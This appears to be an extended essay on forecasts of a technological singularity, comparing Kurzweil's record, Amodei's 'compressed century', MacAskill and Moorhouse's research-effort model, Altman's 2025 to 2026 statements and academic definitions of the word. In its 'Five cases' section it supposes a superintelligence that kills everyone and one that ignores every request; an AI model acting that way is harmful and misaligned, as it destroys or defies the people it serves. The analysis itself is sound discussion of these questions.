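The same methods would reduce pollution, since factories that control each molecule need not produce unwanted waste. Filters and nanobots would clean up existing damage. People could also take carbon dioxide from the air and use the carbon as a building material, though Kurzweil warned that removing too much could cool the planet.

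Human-level AI would speed up all this work. Kurzweil imagined scientists a million times more intelligent than today's, working a million times faster. He thought they would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so the extra speed alone accounts for his figure. He assumed experiments and construction would keep up.

### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his date for human-level AI on separate estimates of hardware and software. In 2005 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that level around 2010. He predicted that scientists would scan the brain in ever finer detail and have working models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. By 2029, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person.

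Kurzweil placed the singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions why the singularity should wait until the mid-2040s, since the changes he expected in the early 2030s would already be profound and disruptive. A billion is also a round number, and he could have chosen a million or a trillion.

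Kurzweil expected people to solve many practical problems before the singularity, which he dated to 2045. He expected them to be able to overcome most major diseases in the 2010s, and to have cheap manufacturing in the 2020s and abundant solar energy by about 2030. He described nanorobots overcoming pollution and poverty as "just the precursor" to the singularity. In his account, the singularity could still arrive in 2045 even if people had solved none of these problems by then.

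Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, again predicts that AI will pass the human level by the end of the 2020s. He also stood by 2029 in a *Guardian* interview that year, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. In another 2024 interview, published by the NZ Herald, he showed a chart of 85 years of growth in computing power per dollar as evidence that the singularity was 20 years away. But he has lowered his prediction of how much people will multiply their intelligence by 2045, from a billionfold in 2017 to a millionfold in 2024.

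The forecast for 2029 looks much stronger in December 2026 than it did when Kurzweil made it, although he was partly wrong about how it would be achieved. Scientists do not have working models of the whole brain, and the abilities of language models come mainly from training on enormous amounts of text. But Kurzweil had also written in 2001 that computers would read and understand documents by the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's literature, which is close to what happened.

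### His record in computing and in medicine

Kurzweil claims that 86 per cent of 147 predictions he made were right, as *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reported in 2017. He scored the predictions himself and counted them all equally, so a correct forecast about a gadget can offset a wrong one about cancer. The table compares some of his forecasts from 2005 and earlier with what had happened by December 2026.

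| Forecast | His date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer reached this in 2011 |
| Computers that read and understand documents | 2010s | Language models did this increasingly well from about 2018 |
| 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 | 2020 to 2023 | A graphics card at about that price managed some 5 × 10¹³ in 2023 |
| Eyewear that writes displays onto the retina, in general use | 2009, later the early 2010s | Not in general use |
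| Drugs that let people eat freely without gaining weight | By 2015 | Effective weight-loss drugs from 2021, which work mainly by reducing appetite |
| Ability to overcome most major diseases | 2010s | Not achieved |
| Nanobots routinely in the bloodstream | 2020s | None in routine use |
| Table-top factories for almost any product | 2020s | None |

Kurzweil's computing forecasts have a mixed record, but several came true within a few years of his dates. His main numerical failure was the price of computing. In 2023, $1,000 bought about 200 times less computing than he expected, though the gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use. He also predicted a cheap, pocket-sized reading machine, which arrived late and at a higher price than he expected. *Ray Kurzweil in 2006* (2018) records that a version for a pocket-sized phone cost $1,595 in 2008. An iPhone version cost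 $99 in 2014.

His medical forecasts did much worse, even where the biology was sound. RNA interference works, and American regulators approved the first drug based on it, for a rare nerve disease, in 2018. Later drugs of the same kind treat several other conditions, but these drugs are far from overcoming most major diseases.

Kurzweil's weight-loss forecast is his best in this group. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil expected such drugs in five to ten years. He was wrong about how they would work, but his estimate was much closer to when effective drugs arrived.

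Protein folding shows how a success in computing can leave the medical problem unsolved. Kurzweil expected that from about 2005 supercomputers would be able to simulate how proteins fold, and thought this would greatly speed up drug design. In 2010 a supercomputer simulated a millisecond of a very small protein's motion, and the result closely matched experiments. AI systems have since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins. These tools are valuable, but heart disease and cancer still kill more people than any other diseases.

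Kurzweil made a similar leap with viruses when he treated faster sequencing as a sign that medicine was accelerating. He wrote that scientists took 14 years to sequence HIV but only 31 days to sequence SARS. The HIV figure is wrong, because researchers published the virus's genome in 1985, two years after discovering it. Sequencing did become much faster, but there is still no licensed vaccine against either virus. Health authorities stopped the 2003 SARS outbreak mainly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

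Solar power is the strongest case for Kurzweil outside computing. In 2005 it cost about $2.75 per watt, and he expected the price to fall below $1, the level at which it could compete with other sources. Panels are now far cheaper than that, but manufacturers cut the price mostly by improving ordinary silicon panels and making them in huge numbers, without molecular assemblers. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity and a smaller share of all its energy.

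Kurzweil could reply that the medical forecasts are late, not wrong. But a ten-year delay matters more in medicine than in computing, because someone who plans to live from one of his bridges to the next could die during it.

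## A century of progress in a decade: versions without a sudden break

Kurzweil predicted a century of progress in 25 years by extrapolating from past trends. In 2024 and 2025, other writers predicted a century of progress in ten years or less by considering how much research AI systems could do once they were at least as good as human scientists. These writers still expected cures and abundance, but they did not expect growth to become infinite, and they thought people could broadly foresee what the machines would achieve.

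### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei is a former biologist and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By powerful AI he meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and to direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, forming what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

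Amodei rejected the view, which he called "the Singularity", that such machines would transform the world within seconds or days, because they would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments. He found it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, since he could think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would speed up progress. He borrowed an idea from economics to work out how fast progress might be.

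The marginal return to something is how much people gain by adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task requires.

He listed five things that could hold back even a very intelligent machine. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, and cleverer physicists might not be able to choose between them without more measurements. The third is that some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times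 as accurate extend the forecast by only ten days. The fourth is people, who impose limits through laws, habits and government decisions. The fifth is the laws of physics.

Amodei expected intelligence to get around some of these limits in time, for example by designing laboratory tests to replace experiments on animals. He also thought AI would probably help build better AI, but that this would matter less than people imagine, because the other limits would remain. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on Good's intelligence explosion.

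He thought the returns to intelligence were high in biology. He estimated that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. Examples include mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his reasons was that a tiny number of researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Another was that many discoveries could have been made years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

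This evidence has other explanations. Successful researchers attract money and good colleagues, which help them succeed again. And biologists worked out what CRISPR does in bacteria partly by comparing its DNA with viral DNA in databases, which were far too small for this in the 1980s, so some of the 25 years may have been unavoidable.

Amodei concluded from the tenfold speed-up that biology and medicine could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". These ranges span from 5 times the normal pace (50 years in 10) to 20 times (100 years in 5). He was very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years in five to ten. These views are compatible. If a treatment needs five year-long experiments in sequence, extra laboratories cannot shorten the five years, but a thousand laboratories could develop a thousand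 such treatments in that time.

Amodei expected reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years. He thought that cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95 per cent or more. In support, he pointed out that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2 per cent a year. But at that rate, a 95 per cent fall in deaths would take almost 150 years. Fifty years of progress would cut deaths by 64 per cent and a century by 87 per cent, and the rest would have to come from new methods, such as the treatments he expected AI to tailor to each tumour's genome.

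He was less confident about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions can defeat good plans. He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" was economic growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in the same five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, and only the second is close to China's level of roughly $13,000. Population growth would lower both figures.

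The essay also discusses peace and government, and work and meaning, but Amodei makes no comparable forecast for these topics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI would favour peace or democracy. Although he dislikes the word "singularity", his compressed century fits its problem-solving sense well for disease, partly for poverty and hardly at all for war.

Amodei's company benefits when people believe such forecasts, but he gave reasons that biologists can check. He wrote that he had said little about the benefits of AI before, partly because AI companies that praise them can sound like propagandists. In 2026 he still thought a century of medical progress in ten years was possible, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* By then he was writing more about the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described the earlier essay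 as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made a similar forecast for technology as a whole, based on how fast the supply of AI is growing. To illustrate this pace, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Astronauts walk on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. An atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

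The estimate starts from research effort, which they measured by how many human researchers it would take to do the same thinking. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI researchers by

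10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year

That is growth of 2,400 per cent a year, or 600 times the human rate. It adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research. But once AI does as much research as people do, which the paper calls parity, total effort starts to grow almost as fast as AI effort.

The figure for falling costs is based partly on the price of matching GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on a standard test of knowledge. In less than three years, that price fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But models with the same score may not be equally good at research, so the number of useful AI researchers could grow more slowly than the fall in price suggests.

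MacAskill and Moorhouse used a standard economic model to estimate how much progress research effort produces. The model allows for discoveries getting harder and for researchers duplicating one another's work. They found that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress.

A simplified model shows where such figures come from. Let p be the progress made, counted in years at today's rate, and let R be research effort as a multiple of today's. If effort must grow by 4 per cent a year just to keep up the present pace, then each year of progress makes the next about 4 per cent harder:

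dp/dt = R / e^(0.04p)

If R grows steadily at a rate s, the solution is

e^(0.04p) = 1 + (0.04/s)(e^(st) − 1)

In this version, a century of progress in ten years requires R to grow about 900-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows about fivefold a year after parity, or roughly ten-million-fold in a decade. The formula then gives about 310 years of progress, consistent with their figure of over 300.

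The simplified model ignores duplicated work. If duplication meant that only the square root of R counted, and the difficulty were still set to match today's pace, the conservative scenario would give about 220 years of progress. Progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, so even if the scenario overstated the growth in effort tenfold, the simplified model would still give about 260 years instead of 310.

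These calculations cover only thinking, but research also needs experiments, equipment and physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted that these needs would slow progress. They therefore assumed that a century of progress in a decade would take ten times as much growth in research effort, and still judged it more likely than not. The factor of ten was not measured. Using it also assumes that extra thought can substitute for experiments, which may not be true of a drug trial that takes five years however carefully anyone plans it.

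Their claim is also about average progress across all fields. They pointed out that it could come true with no progress at all in medicine, provided that fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. This makes their forecast easier to defend than Amodei's but less useful to patients.

Like Amodei, they did not rely on an intelligence explosion. They thought there was a roughly even chance that AI would improve its own software at an accelerating rate, but their conservative scenario assumes it doesn't. Forethought is not an AI company, so it has less to gain from optimism about the technology. But the announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presented the paper as an agenda for Forethought's own work, which gives it some reason to want the subject to seem important.

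### Altman's smooth curve

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, opens with the claim that people are "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took this horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman added that AI was not yet updating its own code autonomously, but that people were using AI tools to build better AI, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

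Vinge had used the black hole to mean that nobody outside can see in, but Altman seems to have meant a point of no return. A traveller crossing the event horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special, which suits an essay about a change that feels ordinary. Altman thought people would quickly get used to each new wonder and start asking for the next.

Altman explained why fast progress might never feel like a sudden break. From any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If an ability doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold over any ten years, whether they start in 2025 or 2035. This is true of exponential growth, but it does not show that progress will stay exponential.

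He expected other processes to speed up progress too. Money earned from AI would pay for more data centres. If people built the first million humanoid robots, those robots might then run the mines, lorries and factories that make more of them. If their number doubled every year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years. As robots took over the building of data centres, the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity. He said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour a dollar would buy the electricity for nearly 20,000 queries.

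Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thought that with both, and good governance, people could "theoretically have anything else". This promise is broader than Amodei's or MacAskill and Moorhouse's, but Altman did not consider what else might run short. Like Good, he made his promise conditional on control of the machines. He wrote that people should first solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

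*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats Altman's essay as serious but also meant to persuade, starting with its reassuring title. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is harsher and compares many of Altman's statements to sales pitches. OpenAI does need investors to pay for the kind of data centres he described and the public to tolerate them.

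### "In" the singularity in July, "on the eve" of it in December

Altman told the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026 that people were now in the singularity. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". The article described the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself.

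Others thought he had spoken too soon. Brian Jackson, the research director who commented on the Hugging Face attack, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and that neither had happened. OpenAI had still been able to shut down its models. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) also rejected the claim.

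In an interview released on 6 December by a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Altman said people were "on the eve of the singularity". In *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, Stanciuc (2026) explained the word this time as the point where AI drives change faster than people can follow.

The July and December statements can both be true only if "singularity" changed its meaning, because a period that began in July cannot still lie ahead in December. The July statement makes sense if the word means that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In December, Altman was looking ahead to models that could produce previously impossible inventions, and he wondered what daily life would be like amid so much discovery. He may have been speaking loosely. The black hole comparison would reconcile the December remark with his 2025 essay, because a traveller crosses the event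 horizon before reaching the singularity, but it would make the July remark premature.

In the December interview, Altman also named some solutions, saying that colds would be over and that people would find it unimaginable to go to a party and then feel horrible for five days. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) also listed nanobots and a space elevator, a cable that would carry loads from the ground into orbit. Altman thought AI would lower prices so much that people might live far better even if gross domestic product (GDP) fell. GDP counts goods and services at their prices, so if a $100 service becomes free, GDP may fall by $100 even though people still have the service.

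Colds are a harder target than they sound, because well over a hundred viruses cause them. Altman expected big progress in biology and medicine next, but admitted that experts disagree about how much AI can help when experiments are slow and data is scarce. Sanders mentioned rentosertib, a lung drug that Insilico Medicine created with generative AI. In 2026, Insilico gave it to the first patient in a new trial, planned for 320 patients over 52 weeks.

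Altman combined these promises with a request for limits. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards before each step up. According to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the limit could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. In the December interview, Altman said he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted shared limits on how fast and how far it could go.

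One of his reasons was that people should still be able to "make good predictions about the future". In effect, he wanted a policy to prevent Vinge's prediction horizon by keeping superhuman minds close enough to human ability for people to follow them. He did not think the limit had to last forever, because people would get smarter too, much as Lorrey had argued on the Extropians list in 1998.

The limits could delay the solutions. If designing a working nanobot requires a machine far smarter than people, a cap on how far AI may surpass people would postpone nanobots until the cap was raised. Altman called the conclusion regretful for a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

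Amodei called for a speed limit of his own on 30 November. Landymore reported that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the race to driving fast through fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough.

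Both companies have commercial reasons to prefer common limits, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but they also have reasons to keep going. Weeks before Amodei's essay, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the company had stated in its share offering filing that it might soon reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra thought it already had. These reports are evidence of faster AI research, but not yet of faster progress in medicine.

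### When the forecasts fall due

Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which would put the results he predicted between 2031 and 2036. It may be hard to agree on when powerful AI has arrived, because AI systems can meet different parts of his definition in different years. In 2026 they could already prove famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, but that does not make them better than a Nobel Prize winner at planning years of laboratory work.

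MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to match human research effort within two decades, or by about 2045. It could happen much sooner. Forethought's summary, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggested that the acceleration might begin before 2030. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

| Forecast | Source | Due | Can people check it? |
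|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that find novel insights | Altman | 2026 | Yes, and it came true in mathematics |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world | Altman | 2027 | Partly, because he did not specify the tasks |
| "Wildly abundant" intelligence and energy | Altman | 2030s | Only roughly, because he gave no amounts |
| Cancer cases and deaths down by 95 per cent | Amodei | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Yes, from health statistics |
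| Human lifespan of 150 years | Amodei | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Not by then, as he admitted |
| A century of technological progress | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Within 10 years of parity | Only roughly, because nobody has an agreed measure |
| An end to colds | Altman, reported by Sanders | No date | Yes, if it happens, but it cannot be late |

Altman hedged his first two dated forecasts with "likely" and "may", so a robot that arrived in 2028 would hardly refute him. Amodei's forecast for cancer is the best test of the problem-solving sense because it specifies a harm, an amount and a period, though he called 95 per cent only possible.

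New limits on AI would make the forecasts harder to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast applies only if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. If companies or governments adopt the limits that Altman and Amodei want, a decade of slower progress will not show that the forecast was wrong.

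## How the definitions differ when tested on hard cases

The word "singularity" has no agreed definition, so Altman could say in July 2026 that the singularity was under way and in December that it was still ahead. Several writers who have tried to sort out the word's meanings disagree about what a singularity must involve, and few include solved problems in the definition.

### How the meanings became mixed

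In March 2000 *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, published a letter from Yudkowsky complaining that people had lost track of what "singularity" meant. Vinge had taken the term from the physics of black holes. Other people then extended graphs to calculate when his singularity would arrive, and some, including Yudkowsky, speculated half-seriously that progress after it would become infinite. Eventually people used the word for any graph of the future that reached infinity, even one of world population growth, which has nothing to do with greater minds.

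One of the graphs did concern a practical problem. It gave the date when human lifespan would start to rise by more than one year every year, so that people could expect to have more years left as they aged. Medicine might achieve this without any superhuman mind, and such a mind might choose not to pursue it. But enthusiasts used such graphs to predict when the singularity would come, which made it easy to think of longer lives as part of the word's meaning.

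Yudkowsky defined the singularity as the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of people's predictions. He dismissed the emphasis on accelerating change as a departure from the historical meaning. This is not quite fair, because the remark Ulam reported in 1958 was about accelerating technology.

### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 Yudkowsky had stopped insisting on one meaning. In "Three Major Singularity Schools", posted that year on the blog of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), he gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

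The accelerating change school, which includes Kurzweil, expects technology to keep speeding up. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which people can use to predict when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school expects greater minds to make the future very strange, and its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. The intelligence explosion school follows Good, and its strong claim is that the explosion continues until it reaches physical limits.

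Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste". He pointed out that their core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's trend in computing to 2099 assumes that the curve will stay the same after machines surpass people. An intelligence explosion would make the curve much steeper, and if the future were absolutely unpredictable, the curve would be useless for predicting it.

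Yudkowsky also argued that a school of thought needs premises and conclusions as well as a definition. An Extropian FAQ had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made this moment interesting apart from its definition. The problem-solving definition has a similar weakness on its own, because calling a period of rapid cures "the singularity" gives no reason to expect one. That reason has to come from a claim about intelligence or technology.

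Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, divided the meanings more finely and found nine, none of which is the end of disease or poverty. Five are close to the three schools: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, and a prediction horizon. The other four are a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the point where growth begins to slow, and infinite progress, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, found plausible.

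These meanings often overlap, but a scenario can fit one and not another. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows at a constant rate. If people score 100, and machines start at 20 and gain 2 points a year, the machines catch up after 40 years and then move ahead, so superintelligence eventually emerges without any acceleration. If the singularity is instead the point where growth begins to slow, it may already have happened in some fields. Sandberg mentions an analysis by D. J. LePoire that put the midpoint of progress in physics in 1925.

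### What philosophers and futurists require

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) brought the subject to the attention of many academic philosophers. It distinguishes a loose sense of the term, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers preferred a sense between the two, in which the singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite.

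In Chalmers's argument, people first create human-level AI, which leads to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, so his singularity doesn't have to be sudden.

Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. Suppose that every two years of their own working time, machines build successors that are twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. As in Yudkowsky's halving series, infinitely many generations would fit into four years by the clock. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. If they gained only speed, Chalmers would not call the result a singularity, because he did not count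 extra speed alone as extra intelligence. But those faster machines might still find many cures.

Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits of a singularity, and the end of the human race among its potential dangers. On his definition, a singularity could have either result, so neither is part of what the word means.

Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), concluded that the different accounts shared the ideas of acceleration and discontinuity, a radical turning point in human history. Eden added superintelligence in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), saying the earlier definition had taken it for granted.

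Eden, a computer scientist, also found that people used the word both for a scenario in which machines gravely threaten human existence and for one in which people enhance their own minds and bodies until their descendants overcome disease, ageing and hunger. He blamed this ambiguity for "endless confusion". The division is too neat, since Amodei and Good both hoped that machines would cure diseases for people who had not been enhanced. But it explains how the word can suggest benefits to one person and danger to another.

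Whether something is a discontinuity depends partly on the scale. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and the emergence of superintelligence, but he sees no reason to think that this step will matter more in the history of the universe than earlier ones, such as the emergence of life. Chaisson therefore rejects the singularity on Eden's definition, although he and the singularity's advocates could expect the same machines.

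The futurist David Wood, reviewing the 2012 book for the blog *Singularity Hypotheses*, complained that its contributors often spoke "right past each other". His own definition, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, requires an unprecedented break in human history, triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people. The break must take no more than about a decade once it starts, and its outcome must be practically impossible to foresee.

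Wood's time limit is unusually strict. If superintelligence took 15 years to transform the world, Chalmers could call this a singularity but Wood could not. Wood also considered whether people can issue urgent warnings about an outcome they can't foresee. He compared the singularity to a nuclear bomb whose trigger depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can say when it will explode, but everybody knows the result will be devastating. However, people are sure about the bomb because they know what such bombs do, and they have no similar experience of superintelligence.

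### Growth without greater minds

Some economists use "singularity" for a sharp rise in economic growth. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, described a familiar slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience limits how much they invest, and a fast mode, in which returns are so high that only the world's wealth limits investment. Ten years later, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum), he compared the coming change to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and thought that machines with human-level intelligence could cause it.

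Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson's estimate that if the next transition resembled the last two, growth would become 60 to 250 times as fast, and the world economy would double in a week to a month instead of about 15 years. These figures are not quite consistent, because dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months. Hanson's earlier analysis, which Sandberg summarises, gave a doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial era. The same speedup would reduce that to 9 to 38 days, which is close to his week to a month.

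In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus defines the singularity more loosely, as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply. For him, the main question is how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour.

Hanson discussed one of Nordhaus's simulations in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*. The amount of labour stays constant, while technology makes capital, which here includes computers and software, 10 per cent more productive every year. Businesses can replace labour with capital fairly easily, so capital earns a growing share of all income. When that share is close to 100 per cent, output is roughly proportional to AK, where K is the amount of capital and A is its productivity. If people invest a fixed fraction of output, and wear is small enough to ignore, then

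dK/dt = sAK

where s is a constant. The growth rate of capital is sA, which itself rises by 10 per cent a year and so doubles about every seven years. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, and the model contains no superhuman mind. Hanson reported that the best available estimates contradicted four of the six predictions Nordhaus drew from the model. That is evidence against an approaching economic singularity, but it says little about whether engineers are close to building a superintelligence.

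Output in this model never becomes infinite at a finite date, which is what a singularity in the strict mathematical sense requires. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the word only in that strict sense, and is not sure that anyone in the field expects such an infinity in reality. He gives a simple test. If a quantity A starts at A₀ and grows at the rate f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is

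T = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The time A takes to reach infinity is finite for hyperbolic growth and infinite for exponential growth. It is also infinite when A grows at the rate A log A, which gives a double exponential like Kurzweil's, so his model has no singularity in Ord's sense.

| Definition | Cause | Duration | Predictability | Solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's prediction horizon | Minds greater than human, by any route | Hours to decades | Low, by definition | Absent |
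| Kurzweil's accelerating change | Technology that speeds up its own progress | A period of unstated length | High, from trends | Likely effect, much of it before 2045 |
| Chalmers's intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems that create better ones | Up to decades for each step | Not specified | Absent, though a possible effect |
| Eden's three conditions | Acceleration that leads to superintelligence | Hours to decades | Low | Likely effect if people enhance themselves, otherwise absent |
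| Wood's four-part definition | AI comprehensively more intelligent than people | At most about a decade | Very low, by definition | Absent |
| Economists' explosive growth | Machines that can replace labour, or another powerful technology | Not fixed | Fairly high, from economic models | Absent |
| Ord's mathematical sense | Feedback strong enough to reach infinity | Ends at a finite date | The formula gives the date but nothing after it | Absent |
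| Problem-solving sense | Greater intelligence or faster technology | Years or a few decades | The main results are known in advance | Part of the meaning |

### Five cases

Suppose machines design better machines until one is a superintelligence, and two years later it kills everyone. This is a singularity for Chalmers, Eden and Wood, and also for Vinge, who listed extinction among the possible results. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, again called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, but he probably meant that a catastrophe such as nuclear war might prevent it. Kurzweil's definition is harder to apply, because it requires technology to transform human life and here technology ends it. There might even be explosive economic growth, if the machines went on producing things. In the problem-solving sense this is not a singularity, since illness and hunger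 would end only because everyone had died.

Suppose a superintelligence comes into existence but does nothing, ignoring every request and designing no successor. This would be a singularity under one of Sandberg's nine meanings, the emergence of superintelligence. For Chalmers, it would be a singularity if the machine was the last in a line of machines that each designed a better one, even if nothing outside the laboratory changed. It would not be one if people had designed the same machine directly. Chalmers's argument allows for an idle machine, because he counts disinclination among the things that could stop an intelligent system from creating a better one.

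The idle machine does not meet the definitions of Eden and Wood, who require a break in human history, or of economists, who require faster growth. It only half meets Yudkowsky's 2000 definition, because a greater mind exists but next year's wheat harvest is as easy to predict as before. People might still worry about what the machine would do if it began to act, so Vinge could reasonably say that they had reached a prediction horizon, even though the machine would not have eliminated any disease.

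In the third case, the world economy grows by 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times its recent rate, without any superhuman minds. Output doubles about every 2.6 years and is almost 14 times as large after ten years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers growth of 20 to 30 per cent possible once computing power and robots can replace human labour as the main source of growth, but notes that infinite output is physically impossible. This sharp acceleration would be a singularity by Nordhaus's standard. The tenfold increase in the growth rate is well short of the 60-fold increase in Hanson's forecast, though he might still call it an overwhelming departure from earlier trends. Kurzweil's definition could fit if the new technology changed people's lives deeply enough.

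This growth would not be a singularity for Vinge, Chalmers or Wood, because it involves no superhuman mind. It might satisfy the 2012 version of Eden's definition but not the 2016 version, which requires superintelligence. The definition in *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires some quantity to grow at an accelerating rate and cause a break in human history, and that quantity could be economic output. Whether the growth would be a singularity in the problem-solving sense depends on what the economy produces and who receives it. Output could grow 14-fold through data centres and robots while a billion people remained poor.

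In a fourth case, AI keeps proving major mathematical conjectures while hospitals treat patients much as they did in 2025. Two proofs from autumn 2026 suggest this case. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. In November people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

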